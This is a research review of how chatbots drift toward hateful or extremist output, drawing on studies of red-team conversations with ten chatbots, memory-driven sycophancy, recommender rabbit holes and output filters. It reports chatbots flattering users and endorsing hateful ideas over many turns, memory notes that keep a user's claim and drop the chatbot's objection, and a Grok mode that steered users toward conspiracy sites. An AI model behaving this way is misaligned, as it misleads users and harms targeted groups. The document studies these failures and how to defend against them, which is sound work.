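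The researchers tested whether models act on their new opinions, using tasks in which a choice, such as picking a vegan restaurant, implies a view. GPT-5 changed 40.6 percent of these choices after a debate. In longer attempts at persuasion, the stated opinions changed early, while the choices kept changing as the conversation continued. The researchers measured everything immediately afterwards, so they don't know how long a shift lasts or whether a few ordinary questions would undo it.

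### Ten chatbots and three kinds of hatred

In July 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism, published the results of testing ten chatbots in hateful conversations. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) describes how two analysts posed as users interested in antisemitism, misogyny or hatred of migrants. For each subject they played someone who was curious, someone already convinced, and someone who wanted to act. Each conversation had ten turns, and the chatbots gave 1,800 replies in all.

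The analysts scored every reply from 1 to 5. A reply scored 1 if it clearly rejected the harmful idea, 3 if it partly validated the idea, 4 if it clearly reinforced the idea, and 5 if it endorsed or helped with actual harm. ISD treated scores of 4 and 5 as high-risk.

| Chatbot | Type | Average score | High-risk replies out of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | General | 1.1 | 0 |
| Grok | General | 1.3 | 2 |
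| ChatGPT | General | 1.4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | General | 1.4 | 2 |
| Character.ai | Companion | 1.6 | 5 |
| Meta AI | General | 1.8 | 3 |
| Gemini | General | 1.9 | 14 |
| Replika | Companion | 2.2 | 6 |
| Nomi | Companion | 2.2 | 22 |
| Arya | Fringe | 4.2 | 162 |

Arya belongs to Gab, a social network that has drawn scrutiny for its use by the far right. It is a poor example of drift because its output was extreme from the start, which reflects how Gab built it. Even when the analyst was only curious, 97 percent of Arya's replies encouraged or escalated the hateful idea, and its average score was the same on the tenth turn as on the first.

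The other nine, which ISD calls mainstream, produced 54 high-risk replies, or one in 30. Their average score rose from 1.6 on the first turn to 2.1 on the tenth. About half of this rise came from two companion chatbots, Nomi, which went from 1.4 to 2.9, and Replika, which went from 1.6 to 2.4. In some conversations, Nomi rejected a misogynist or other extremist idea at first but had adopted it by the end. DeepSeek's score rose from 1.1 to 1.6, while Grok's hardly changed. Claude's score did not rise, and ISD found that it was the only model that consistently de-escalated. Claude recognised where a conversation was heading and suggested that the user take constructive steps and talk to someone they trusted.

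However, the rising scores may partly reflect rising pressure from the analysts. Only the first two messages in each conversation were fixed. After that the analysts had a script, but they wrote their own follow-ups when a chatbot validated something harmful or contradicted itself. A chatbot that gave way therefore faced harder questions about the same point, while one that stood firm gave the analysts less to follow up on. A real user would probably do the same, but this makes it hard to tell how much of the rise came from the chatbot's own earlier replies. ISD could have separated the two effects by sending the tenth message to a new chat. If the answer were just as bad there, the cause would be the message rather than the nine turns before it.

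The mainstream chatbots' scores are slight evidence against the pressure explanation. They averaged 1.8 with the curious user, 1.6 with the convinced one and 1.7 with the one who wanted to act, so more extreme messages did not by themselves produce worse replies. But a follow-up aimed at a weak point applies a different kind of pressure from an extreme opening message.

Dukić and colleagues also looked at which kinds of reply follow each other. Among mainstream chatbots, agreement without criticism made up about 20 percent of all replies, but 39 percent of those that came right after a reply of the same kind. Most of this difference could arise because some chatbots agree far more than others, even if one accommodating answer doesn't make another more likely. Nomi agreed without criticism in 49 percent of its replies, while Claude, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok each did so in 3 to 7 percent.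 If every chatbot had picked each reply independently at its own usual rate, agreement would still have followed agreement about 32 percent of the time.

ISD configured the companions as friends who were loyal, edgy, judgement-free and unafraid to speak the truth. These traits resemble the instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's praise of Hitler, so the companions' higher scores may have come partly from the characters ISD gave them.

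### Can a role-played character show that a model has changed?

In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) created characters of this kind from the answers of 3,309 people in an American survey. They turned each person's answers into a description, such as a 34-year-old Catholic secretary with three children who is slightly conservative and distrusts strangers. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, played each character. A second copy of the model, the influencer, tried to make the character's beliefs more extreme over 30 turns.

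Every five turns, the researchers asked the character how important the belief was, how it felt about supporters and opponents, and how much money and time it would give. They also asked whether it would join a protest that might turn violent, and whether it would go to war for the belief. They kept these questions out of the conversation so the answers would not influence later turns.

Sometimes the influencer worked on a belief that the character already considered important. In other conversations it worked on one that the character had picked from a list as mattering least to it, such as "Mountains are more inspiring than beaches." The researchers compared the two with

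Δ = (R − R₀) − (P − P₀)

R is the average answer when the influencer pushed an important belief, and P is the average when it pushed an unimportant one. R₀ and P₀ are the averages after neutral conversations about the same beliefs. Pushing made both kinds of belief more extreme. Δ was positive on all six measures, so reinforcing an existing belief had the stronger effect. Another small model, Qwen3-8B, showed the same two results.

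This fits the idea that a chatbot drifts most easily in a direction its context already favours. But the experiment is about intensity rather than hatred. The characters became more willing to go to war for their important beliefs, which were typically as harmless as "Retirement enhances quality of life".

A model can easily write that a character would go to war over the benefits of retirement after the character has spent 30 turns hearing how much the belief matters, though it would be strange for a person to do so. The influencer's instructions also included extreme commitments, including 80 hours a week and $10,000 a month, which the character could have copied. Seckin and colleagues considered this possibility and also asked about a related belief that the influencer had not been told to push. That belief became more extreme too, while an unrelated one changed much less, so copied numbers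 are less likely to be the whole explanation. However, a model that is good at playing characters could also produce this pattern, because a fanatic about fresh air probably cares about exercise.

By the end of the conversations, the model dropped the role in about 6 to 8 percent of its answers and pointed out that it was an AI without feelings or money, so its ordinary dispositions were still present at least some of the time. The experiment shows that a conversation can make a character more extreme, but not that the model would be more extreme in its own voice. To test that, the researchers could have ended the role-play and asked the model for its opinion, or argued against the new belief to see how quickly the model abandoned it.

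The distinction between the character and the underlying model may matter less to someone using a companion, because the character is the product. A Nomi user who hears misogyny from a "friend" is not helped by the fact that the underlying model would generate objections to it in another chat. But the distinction matters a great deal to a company trying to fix the problem, because a character's description is much easier to change than the model's weights.

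### What memory carries into the next chat

Persistent memory can carry the effects of one conversation into the next. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) uses the term "persistent sycophancy" for a failure in which an assistant accepts a user's claim, writes it into its notes, and then relies on the note in a later chat where it can't see the original conversation.

Suppose a user insists that a hidden group runs the banks, and the chatbot disagrees for three paragraphs, then saves the note "interested in how a hidden group controls the banks". The next chat will start with the claim but not the objection. Ratings may already have trained the model to agree with users, and the note now gives it a record of what this user wants to hear.

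Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested memory using real conversations from 38 American students, who each used a chatbot for two weeks and averaged 90 messages. They gave five models either a student's whole chat history or a short profile drawn from it, then asked for advice on ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. The table shows how often the models suggested no fault on that person's part.

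| Model | No context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

In three of the five models, a short profile of the user had a much larger effect than the full conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise that came with the profile may matter more than the information about the user. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found evidence that summarising itself contributes. It compared three memory systems with plain chat history, using conversations in which a user had expressed a misconception. The memory systems made models more likely to give wrong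 answers that agreed with the user, and extracting notes from the conversations caused much of the increase. Both explanations could be true, since a note can omit the chatbot's objection and also come with an instruction to use the note.

Political views are harder for a chatbot to pick up from ordinary chats. Jain and colleagues asked two of the models to explain government policies, and had the students rate how closely each explanation matched their politics. The match improved only when the model could work out the student's views from the conversations. A chatbot is therefore unlikely to become partisan by accident with a user who mostly asks for recipes, but it has plenty of evidence about the politics of someone who complains about immigrants every evening.

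*PersistBench* (2026) tests a case closer to such a user. It filled the memory with plainly false or very strong opinions, then asked neutral questions that did not call for the user's views. Models often repeated the bias without any pressure in the current chat. Deleting all memories would prevent this but also remove useful ones, such as an allergy. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) therefore tests whether a model can tell when to use a memory, update it, limit it to certain subjects or ignore it.

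*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026), the main test that follows users across many chats, provides little evidence on long-term drift because it asked models to predict the user's beliefs rather than state their own. It tested seven older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 2,400 simulated histories of 10 to 50 chats each. Giving the models the five most relevant earlier chats improved their predictions after the user had met new evidence. It barely changed their "drift" scores, which went from 0.63 to 0.61 for GPT-4o and from 0.79 to 0.81 for Claude. Myakala and colleagues conclude that drift is a problem of judgement rather than access to past chats.

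The formula for this score doesn't support that conclusion. It multiplies the change in the model's prediction by the change in the user's actual belief, in chats where the user's belief is supposed to stay the same. The product should therefore be zero, and every model should get a perfect score of 1 however much its predictions change. The actual scores were between 0.57 and 0.81, which may be because people labelled the beliefs slightly inconsistently.

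The other memory tests are sounder, but they measure agreement about everyday conflicts, misconceptions and opinions. Nobody has yet followed a chatbot with memory through months of hateful conversations with the same person. A chatbot could plausibly drift this way, because users hold such conversations, chatbots save notes from them, and most models in these tests agreed more when they had the notes.

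### Conversations that reduce hatred

A chatbot that gives in to a user may also strengthen the user's beliefs. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, a British man, set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II after long exchanges with a Replika "girlfriend" that affirmed his fantasies. In *You Talkin' to Me?*, Allen (2025) discusses this and a few similar cases, and stresses that they are rare and usually involve serious mental illness or other vulnerabilities.

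A conversation can also weaken a user's hateful beliefs, even when the user starts out committed to them. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports a preregistered experiment, meaning the researchers published their plan before collecting data. They recruited 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory and asked them to describe the belief and their evidence for it. Some then discussed it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to talk them out of it. Others either chatted with Claude about working from home or just read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

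The factual discussions substantially reduced belief in the conspiracy theories compared with the other two conditions. People who started with an unfavourable view of Jews also came to view them more favourably. The bare warning gave no counterarguments and had a weaker effect, which suggests that the facts caused much of the reduction in belief.

The experiment measured the users' beliefs, not Claude's replies, but Claude could hardly have changed so many minds if it had been coming to agree with them. Believers' messages filled much of its context, as in any such conversation, but here the context also held, on every turn, an instruction to debunk the belief. The discussions were short, so they don't show whether Claude would still resist the belief after 50 turns or with months of the user's opinions in its memory.

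The subject probably helped too, because there is ample evidence against the claim that Jews invented the Holocaust, and a model can return to it whenever a user objects. Evidence can't settle a moral dilemma in the same way, which may be one reason why a later Claude model changed a quarter of its answers in Geng and colleagues' debates. Hateful opinions often mix factual claims with value judgements. A chatbot can correct a false crime figure about migrants, but it can't look up an answer to "don't you think there are just too many of them?", and instructions to be loyal and judgement-free encourage a companion chatbot to agree.

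## Do chains of related suggestions lead a chatbot toward extremist text?

A chatbot can come across hateful text that none of its users typed, because software often chooses what the chatbot reads next. A suggestion chain is a sequence of items or questions, each offered as related to the one before. The fear that such chains lead to extremist material comes from YouTube. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in The New York Times that the site's recommendations seemed to "constantly up the stakes", as Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) recount in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. She wrote that videos of Donald Trump's rallies led to white supremacist rants, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. The idea that recommendations become steadily more extreme became known as the rabbit hole.

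For a chain of suggestions to push a chatbot toward extremist output, the suggested items must become more extreme along the chain, the chatbot must read them, and reading them must change its output. Researchers have studied the first step on YouTube for years, and most recent studies found little escalation. Reading can change a model's output, since Grok 4 answered some political questions differently after reading long texts from the opposing side. But nobody seems to have tested all three steps together on a chatbot.

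### How software picks related items

One method looks for similar content. The software converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) built a simple recommender of this kind for *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*. It averaged the embeddings of the videos a person had just watched, giving the latest ones more weight, and ranked the candidate videos closest to that average first. A speech in favour of stricter border controls and a speech in favour of expelling a minority use many of the same words, so a system like this may well give them similar embeddings.

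Another method looks for shared audiences. A common score is the Jaccard index:

J(A, B) = people who watched both A and B / people who watched at least one of them

Suppose 100 people watched a video about preserving vegetables, 50 watched one about the coming collapse of society, and 30 watched both. Then 120 people watched at least one, so the score is 30/120, or 0.25. The software can link the two videos without any information about their content.

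A third method predicts engagement, using past behaviour to estimate which item a person is most likely to click or watch for a long time. This creates the same incentive as training a model on its most popular posts. Large platforms combine many signals, and outsiders can't see exactly how.

None of these scores measures how extreme an item is. Suggestions based on them lead to extreme material when that material resembles what someone is watching, shares an audience with it or holds people's attention. They can also lead away from extreme material for the same reasons. For example, people who watch extremist videos also watch football, so a system may suggest football videos after extremist ones.

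### Three ways into a chatbot

A chatbot can receive suggestions as retrieved text, as when Grok searches posts on X before it answers. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of this kind of search on Reddit, cites earlier findings that such systems tend to favour short, superficial sources. Searches form a chain if the chatbot uses the results of one to choose the next.

An AI agent can also follow links by itself. If a user asks it to find out why a town flooded, it may open an article, choose a "related" link, read that page and choose again. Each page stays in its context while it chooses the next link. The model's weights matter more than in a single search, because the model chooses the pages as well as reading them.

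The third way is through follow-up questions, which search engines have offered for years under the heading "People Also Ask". *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) explains that clicking a question shows its answer and can add more questions based on that question. Many chatbots now end their replies with similar suggestions. A clicked question enters the conversation as the user's own message, even though software wrote it, so a chatbot that adapts to its user may adapt to opinions the user never expressed.

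All three change only the context, unless the system stores what it read or the company trains on it.

### A worked chain

Suppose every item is ordinary, borderline or extreme, and each suggestion depends only on the current item. The rates below are invented.

| Current item | Next is ordinary | Next is borderline | Next is extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Borderline | 30% | 60% | 10% |
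| Extreme | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Let O, B and E be the shares of steps that are ordinary, borderline and extreme in the long run. Once these shares have settled, the chain must move from ordinary to borderline items as often as it moves back, and likewise between borderline and extreme items:

0.05 · O = 0.30 · B

0.10 · B = 0.50 · E

There are a sixth as many borderline steps as ordinary ones, and a fifth as many extreme steps as borderline ones. Since the three shares add up to 1, 83.3 percent of steps are ordinary, 13.9 percent are borderline and 2.8 percent are extreme.

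A chain that starts with an ordinary item has a 0.5 percent chance of being at an extreme one after two steps and a 1.8 percent chance after five. The chance eventually levels off at 2.8 percent because suggestions can lead back from worse material as well as toward it.

Halving both return rates can represent a system that has learned from the text it processed and become less likely to move on. Borderline items then lead back to ordinary ones 15 percent of the time, and extreme items lead back to borderline ones 25 percent of the time. The extreme share more than triples, to 9.1 percent, even though no item has become more likely to lead to a worse one. The chain stays longer once it reaches extreme material, averaging four steps per visit instead of two.

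The idea of absorption has some theoretical support. *LLM Biases* (2026) argues that if AI agents help to shape the data on which a recommender is retrained, the next version will reproduce and amplify the same patterns. But the paper is about recommendations becoming more alike, which could happen as easily with cookery videos as with extremist text. The halved rates are an assumption, and the example shows only how much its result depends on them.

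### What researchers found on YouTube

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) provides the best-known evidence for a path to extremism. The study sorted political channels into three groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web" were academics and podcasters who discuss subjects such as race and IQ, the "alt-lite" flirted with white supremacist ideas while denying them, and the "alt-right" openly promoted ideas such as a white ethnostate. The researchers then followed commenters through 72 million comments. About 40 percent of the people who commented on alt-right videos in 2018 had at first commented only on videos from the two milder groups. No more than 6 percent had started with mainstream media channels.

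This is good evidence that people moved towards the alt-right, but it doesn't show why. Friends, other websites or their own curiosity could have led them there. The researchers therefore also simulated someone clicking on recommendations at random, 10,000 times from each kind of starting point. When the simulated user started at an alt-lite channel and followed recommended channels, about 4 percent of runs reached an alt-right channel within five clicks. With recommended videos, only about 0.05 percent did.

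In the invented chain, 24 percent of walks that start at a borderline item reach an extreme one within five steps, so its rates look far too high for YouTube in 2019. However, the researchers' walks through channels stopped whenever they left the collected set, and the recommendations were not personalised. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that personalised recommendations could look completely different, and declined to make bold claims about the algorithm.

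Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) included personalisation in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They gave four automated accounts the same history by having each play the same 60 videos that a real person had watched. One account then played that person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed rules, such as always playing the top suggestion in the sidebar. The experiment covered 125 people, most of them viewers of far-right videos.

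On average, the accounts that followed the recommendations saw less partisan videos than the accounts that copied the person, and the gap was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. Their videos also didn't become more partisan as the chain went on. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, whether the account had watched 30 or 120 videos before the switch, but lasted longer on the homepage. This experiment measured a return rate on a real system. It also shows that YouTube's suggestions depend on both the current video and the user's history, which the worked chain leaves out.

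These accounts are probably the closest thing in the YouTube research to an AI agent that always opens the first link. The results suggest that such an agent would not have moved far toward extremist content on YouTube in 2021 and 2022. They are less informative about an agent that chooses among the links, because its own leanings could have the same effect as the viewers' preferences did here.

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) uses data from 1,181 Americans who, in the second half of 2020, installed a browser extension that logged the videos they watched and the recommendations beside them. The researchers counted a rabbit hole only when someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel and subscribed to no channel of that type. Such events made up 0.01 percent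 of video visits and happened to 3 percent of participants. One percent of participants reached an extremist channel this way, a share that would be more than two million people among American adults.

The same records give real values for part of the worked chain if videos from "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised, stand in for borderline items. About 2.4 percent of the recommendations beside these videos pointed to extremist videos, and half pointed to videos that were neither alternative nor extremist. Beside extremist videos, 41.1 percent of recommendations pointed to other extremist videos. Using these figures and keeping the invented 5 percent for the first step lowers the extreme share from 2.8 to about 0.4 percent. The true figure for the first step was probably below 5 percent, since mainstream and other videos very rarely led to alternative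 or extremist ones.

But people don't click at random, and viewers of extremist videos favored recommendations for alternative and extremist channels. These channels made up 54.3 percent of the recommendations they saw and 73.8 percent of those they followed. People who already subscribed to a channel of the same type accounted for 93 percent of views of alternative channels and 85 percent of views of extremist ones, and about half of the visits came from outside YouTube.

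Other research falls between these results and the original alarm. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon et al., 2023) scored videos from −1 for the far left to +1 for the far right. For test accounts that began on the far right, it found a real but tiny rise in the average score along the trail, from +0.77 to +0.79. A systematic review of research on YouTube and problematic content found that six of seven studies of extremism implicated the recommender in some way. One of those studies found extremist videos within two clicks of public campaigns against extremism, which could matter for an agent asked to debunk a conspiracy theory.

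Some of this disagreement is about what counts as a problem, since a short path to an extremist video can exist even if few people take it. The date of a study also matters, because YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 and the more reassuring results all come from after the change. Other platforms may behave differently. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Republican test accounts received about 11.8 percent more recommendations aligned with their own party than Democratic ones did.

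### Did the videos change anyone's mind?

Liu and colleagues tested whether slanted recommendations change people's views. They built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In the first three, participants watched a video on gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, they saw four recommendations, either two or three of which agreed with that video.

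The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had almost no effect on their attitudes. Any shift in attitudes was at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most comparisons showed no detectable change.

The fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole effect directly. Participants watched a fixed series of videos on the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more so. The increasingly extreme series affected their views no more than the constant one. Liu and colleagues also examined YouTube's real recommendations on their topics and found that extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones.

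The participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes, and the researchers can't rule out effects over months or on a small, vulnerable group. They also avoided topics such as white nationalism for ethical reasons. Someone with settled views on the minimum wage may be much harder to persuade than a lonely teenager who has just discovered a conspiracy theory.

The results on people's attitudes also can't be applied to chatbots. A person brings decades of experience to a 23-minute session, whereas a chatbot computes its next reply partly from whatever it has just read. The research on where YouTube's chains of suggestions lead is more useful, since a link leads to the same page whether a person or an agent clicks it.

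### When a language model ranks the suggestions

Companies may use language models to choose recommendations as well as to read them. Ghasemian and colleagues tested whether a model could choose them, using the real viewing histories of 97 Americans. They gave the model summaries of ten videos a person had watched in a row and of the 30 videos YouTube then recommended. They asked it to reorder the 30 to match the person's history. In a second prompt, they also asked it to broaden the range of topics and views and to move down conspiratorial or extreme political videos.

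The table shows the chance that a problematic (conspiratorial or extreme) video ranked above a randomly chosen other video. A score of 0.50 means the ranking favours neither. YouTube's own order scored 0.48.

| Model | Told only to match the history | Also told to broaden views and demote problematic videos |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.50 | 0.24 |

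Matching only a person's history raised problematic videos on two of the three models, and the changed prompt lowered them on all three. The effect comes from giving people more of what they have just watched. It doesn't require a sophisticated system, since the recommender based on embeddings scored 0.68, worse than any of the language models. The changed prompt removed most of the improvement in relevance, but the rankings were still at least about as relevant as YouTube's.

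The researchers don't know why GPT-5.6 Sol behaved differently. It may have a safeguard that the others lack, because it refused 590 of 600 requests when the researchers explicitly told it to favour partisan videos.

These results cover only people with right-leaning histories, since the researchers had few left-leaning sessions. GPT-4o-mini also did the labelling, and human raters agreed with only 62 percent of its "problematic" labels. Some of the videos it flagged were probably just very partisan. A ranking that matches someone's politics would place those videos higher too, so the table may partly measure partisanship.

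Ghasemian and colleagues also tested whether models would favor videos further right than those a user had already watched. They made up moderately right-wing viewing histories and offered videos on the same topic from across the political spectrum. On immigration and elections, the models and the embedding recommender ranked strongly right-wing videos above moderately right-wing ones. On abortion, they ranked the moderately right-wing videos higher. This is the result most like the rabbit hole, but it depends on the topic, and "strongly right-wing" here means strongly conservative, which is far from extremist.

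These tests also didn't have anyone watch the top video and ask the model to rank again, so they couldn't show whether a small push at each step would accumulate or other suggestions would cancel it. They measured which videos a model chose, not what it would write after reading about them.

### A society of simulated users

Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues (2026) did let the effects accumulate in *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks*. They simulated a social network of 100 users, each played by a language model with an opinion from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly in favour), usually about remote work. At each of 200 steps, one user wrote a post and those who saw it updated their opinions. Without recommendations, only the writer's contacts saw the post. With recommendations, the software either added new contacts before the simulation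 began or showed each post to four extra people. It chose people who shared contacts with the writer or, in another version, people who were similar to the writer in both contacts and opinion.

After 200 steps, the average distance from a neutral opinion was 0.80 without recommendations and between 0.90 and 0.92 with them. Polarization, which the researchers measured as the variance of the opinions, was 0.05 to 0.12 higher with recommendations.

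Part of the difference arose because users read more posts when they were given recommendations. When the researchers compared the networks after the same number of posts read, the average distance from neutral was 0.80 without recommendations and 0.85 to 0.87 with them, so roughly half of the increase remained. That remaining increase is small compared with the variation between runs, and there were only ten runs.

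The instructions to the model are a bigger problem. They describe how a post can move a user toward a more extreme version of the user's existing view, either by agreeing with it or by provocatively opposing it. According to the prompt, these responses were optional and most posts change little. Even so, a model given this description may well act it out. The users also had no memory of earlier posts. The simulation shows that recommendations can speed up this kind of process once it exists, but it provides little evidence that models would become more extreme if the prompt didn't describe how.

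### Questions that lead to more questions

Researchers have studied follow-up questions less than videos. *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation* (2026) notes that very few researchers have looked for bias even in search engines' suggested queries, which are much older than chatbots. Researchers who build question suggestions have mostly asked whether the suggestions are useful. In *What's The Latest?* (2021), people who tried a news chatbot found it more stimulating and satisfying when it suggested questions. The researchers had removed most political stories to avoid heated questions, so the trial can't show what happens with extreme subjects.

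Companies can also base suggestions on what people tend to ask next. *Enhancing Discoverability in Enterprise Conversational Systems with Proactive Question Suggestions* (2024) describes this for an assistant in business software. About 30 percent of users' questions expanded on the current topic and 11 percent followed up on the answer, so the designers created a type of suggestion for each. This is harmless there. But if people who ask about vapour trails behind aircraft often go on to ask who is poisoning the sky, a system that learns from their behaviour could suggest that question to somebody who only wanted to know about condensation.

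The user's own choices may add to this. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024) compared how strongly people's queries leaned towards confirming what they already believed when they used ordinary web search and conversational search. The score was 1.5 percent for web search and 15 to 16 percent for conversational search. Showing the sources made no difference. The participants wrote their own questions, but if they chose among suggestions in the same way, they would tend to click the ones that confirmed their views, much as the viewers of extremist videos did.

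FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2026) studied the first question in such a chain in *Just Asking Questions*. They posed as a "casually curious" person, whom FitzGerald describes as the sort who has heard a friend at a barbecue mention the Kennedy assassination. In late 2024 they asked seven chatbots 5 to 15 questions about each of nine conspiracy theories. Some questions were neutral ("What are chemtrails?") and others assumed the theory was true ("Why did the CIA kill JFK?").

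Most chatbots usually countered the theories with facts. They did so 78 percent of the time when the question was leading, compared with 73 percent when it was neutral. So leading questions alone didn't draw out biased answers, which is evidence against a simple version of the suggestion chain.

Results varied a lot by subject. The chatbots pushed back hardest on racist theories, such as the claim that elites are deliberately replacing white people. On the Kennedy assassination, all seven presented conspiracy theories alongside the official account as if they deserved similar weight. FitzGerald and colleagues worry that this apparently harmless subject could lead people to other conspiracy theories, because people who believe one are more likely to believe others. In the worked chain, chatbots may do well at blocking the step to extreme material but poorly at blocking the step to borderline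 material.

Some replies also suggested the next step. Grok-2 Mini told one user that it had debunked the theory that the September 11 attacks were an inside job, then offered ways to explore the theory further. Its "Fun Mode", which xAI has since removed from the menu, directed users to websites that promote the theory. A reply like this can pass a test of factual accuracy and still lead the user to worse material.

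FitzGerald and colleagues asked only prepared questions and didn't follow the chatbots' suggestions, so they can't show where those suggestions would have led. The chatbots they tested are now two years old, and the results may not hold for current ones.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A search of research papers found no experiment that fed a chatbot a chain of related suggestions and measured how its output changed, and none that repeatedly clicked a chatbot's proposed questions to see where they led. Such tests may exist elsewhere, for example inside the companies. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) has the closest published design. It raises the share of extremists in a group of AI agents from zero to about 10 percent and measures how far the other agents' opinions move toward theirs. But the extremists are members of the group, and no recommender leads the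 other agents to them.

A direct test would not be especially difficult:

1. Start 200 chains from ordinary questions, such as why a town flooded. At each of 30 steps, the chatbot opens the top suggestion and reads it.
2. Give a second group of chatbots the same items in random order, and a third group an equal amount of ordinary text on the same subjects.
3. Have people rate how extreme each item is without knowing which group it came from. Their ratings would replace the invented rates in the worked chain with measured ones.
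4. Every ten steps, copy the conversation and put a fixed set of neutral questions to the copy, many times each. Testing a copy keeps the questions from influencing the rest of the chain.
5. Train a new version of the model on the conversations and run the chains again, this time letting both the old and the new version choose among the suggestions.

If the items became more extreme but the chatbot's answers still matched those in the third group, the suggestions would endanger users but not cause drift. If the answers changed equally in the first two groups, the change would depend on the amount of extreme text rather than its order. Only a larger change in the first group would show that gradual escalation has its own effect. The last step would test whether the model had absorbed what it read. If it had, it should return to ordinary items less often than the old version.

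Two hundred chains of 30 steps make 6,000 steps. At the long-run rates in the worked chain, about 170 of those steps would be extreme. Halving the return rates would raise that to about 550. The real numbers would be somewhat lower because every chain starts with an ordinary item, but such a large difference would be easy to see.

The researchers could test follow-up questions by feeding each suggested question back to the chatbot, as the audit of search suggestions did with queries. They should run the test once with a program that always clicks the first suggestion and once with real people. If only the people's chains became more extreme, the company could not fix the problem by changing which suggestion comes first.

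## What do output filters catch, and what do they miss?

An output filter checks each reply and blocks or replaces the harmful ones before the user sees them. It can stop a hateful reply whether the cause is retrained weights, a saved note or a hostile thread on X, which makes it an obvious remedy after a scandal. xAI promised in July 2025 to block hate speech before Grok posted it, but in November Grok was questioning the use of gas chambers at Auschwitz. Filters catch most open abuse but are much worse at catching hate in polite language. Because nearly all of a chatbot's replies are harmless, even an accurate filter may block far more harmless replies than hateful ones.

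### How a filter recognises hate

The simplest filter is a word list, which blocks any reply that contains a listed word. Anyone can see why it blocked a reply, but it treats a slur in a history lesson like a slur in an insult. Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* describes chat rooms that replaced the "ass" in "embarrassing" with asterisks.

A trained classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples to give each text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the filter blocks whatever scores above a threshold. In *Why So Toxic?* (2022), Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues sent messages from 4chan's politics board to a small version of BlenderBot and counted a reply as toxic if Google's Perspective service scored it at 0.5 or more. The chatbot gave a toxic reply to a toxic message in 3.2 percent of exchanges, and to a harmless message in 5.2 percent.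 A company that checked only what users typed would have missed most of these toxic replies.

A company can also have a language model judge each reply according to written instructions. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, using GPT-5-mini to label about 7,800 chatbot-written texts about groups such as Muslims, women and disabled people. Its labels matched human annotators' labels 86 percent of the time. Some of these models can apply a company's own written policy, so the company can change its rules without training a new filter.

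Many current filters are guard models, language models trained only for this task. Most need the finished reply, so the company must either make the user wait or risk showing harmful text before the check is done. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a guard model that checks the reply while the chatbot is writing it. After each token, the guard model estimates the probability that the reply so far is unsafe. It raises an alarm if one estimate reaches 0.975 or two in a row reach 0.70. The company decides whether an alarm cuts off the reply, replaces the rest of it or sends it to a human reviewer.

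### Why most blocked replies may be harmless

Three measures describe how well a filter works:

- Recall is the share of hateful replies that the filter blocks.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless replies that it blocks by mistake.
- Precision is the share of blocked replies that really are hateful.

Suppose a chatbot gives 10 million replies a day, of which 0.1 percent, or 10,000, are hateful. Its filter catches 95 percent of hateful replies and wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless ones. Each day it stops 9,500 hateful replies and misses 500, but it also blocks 99,900 of the 9,990,000 harmless replies. Fewer than 9 percent of the 109,400 replies it blocks are hateful.

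If h is the share of all replies that are hateful, then

precision = recall · h / (recall · h + false positive rate · (1 − h))

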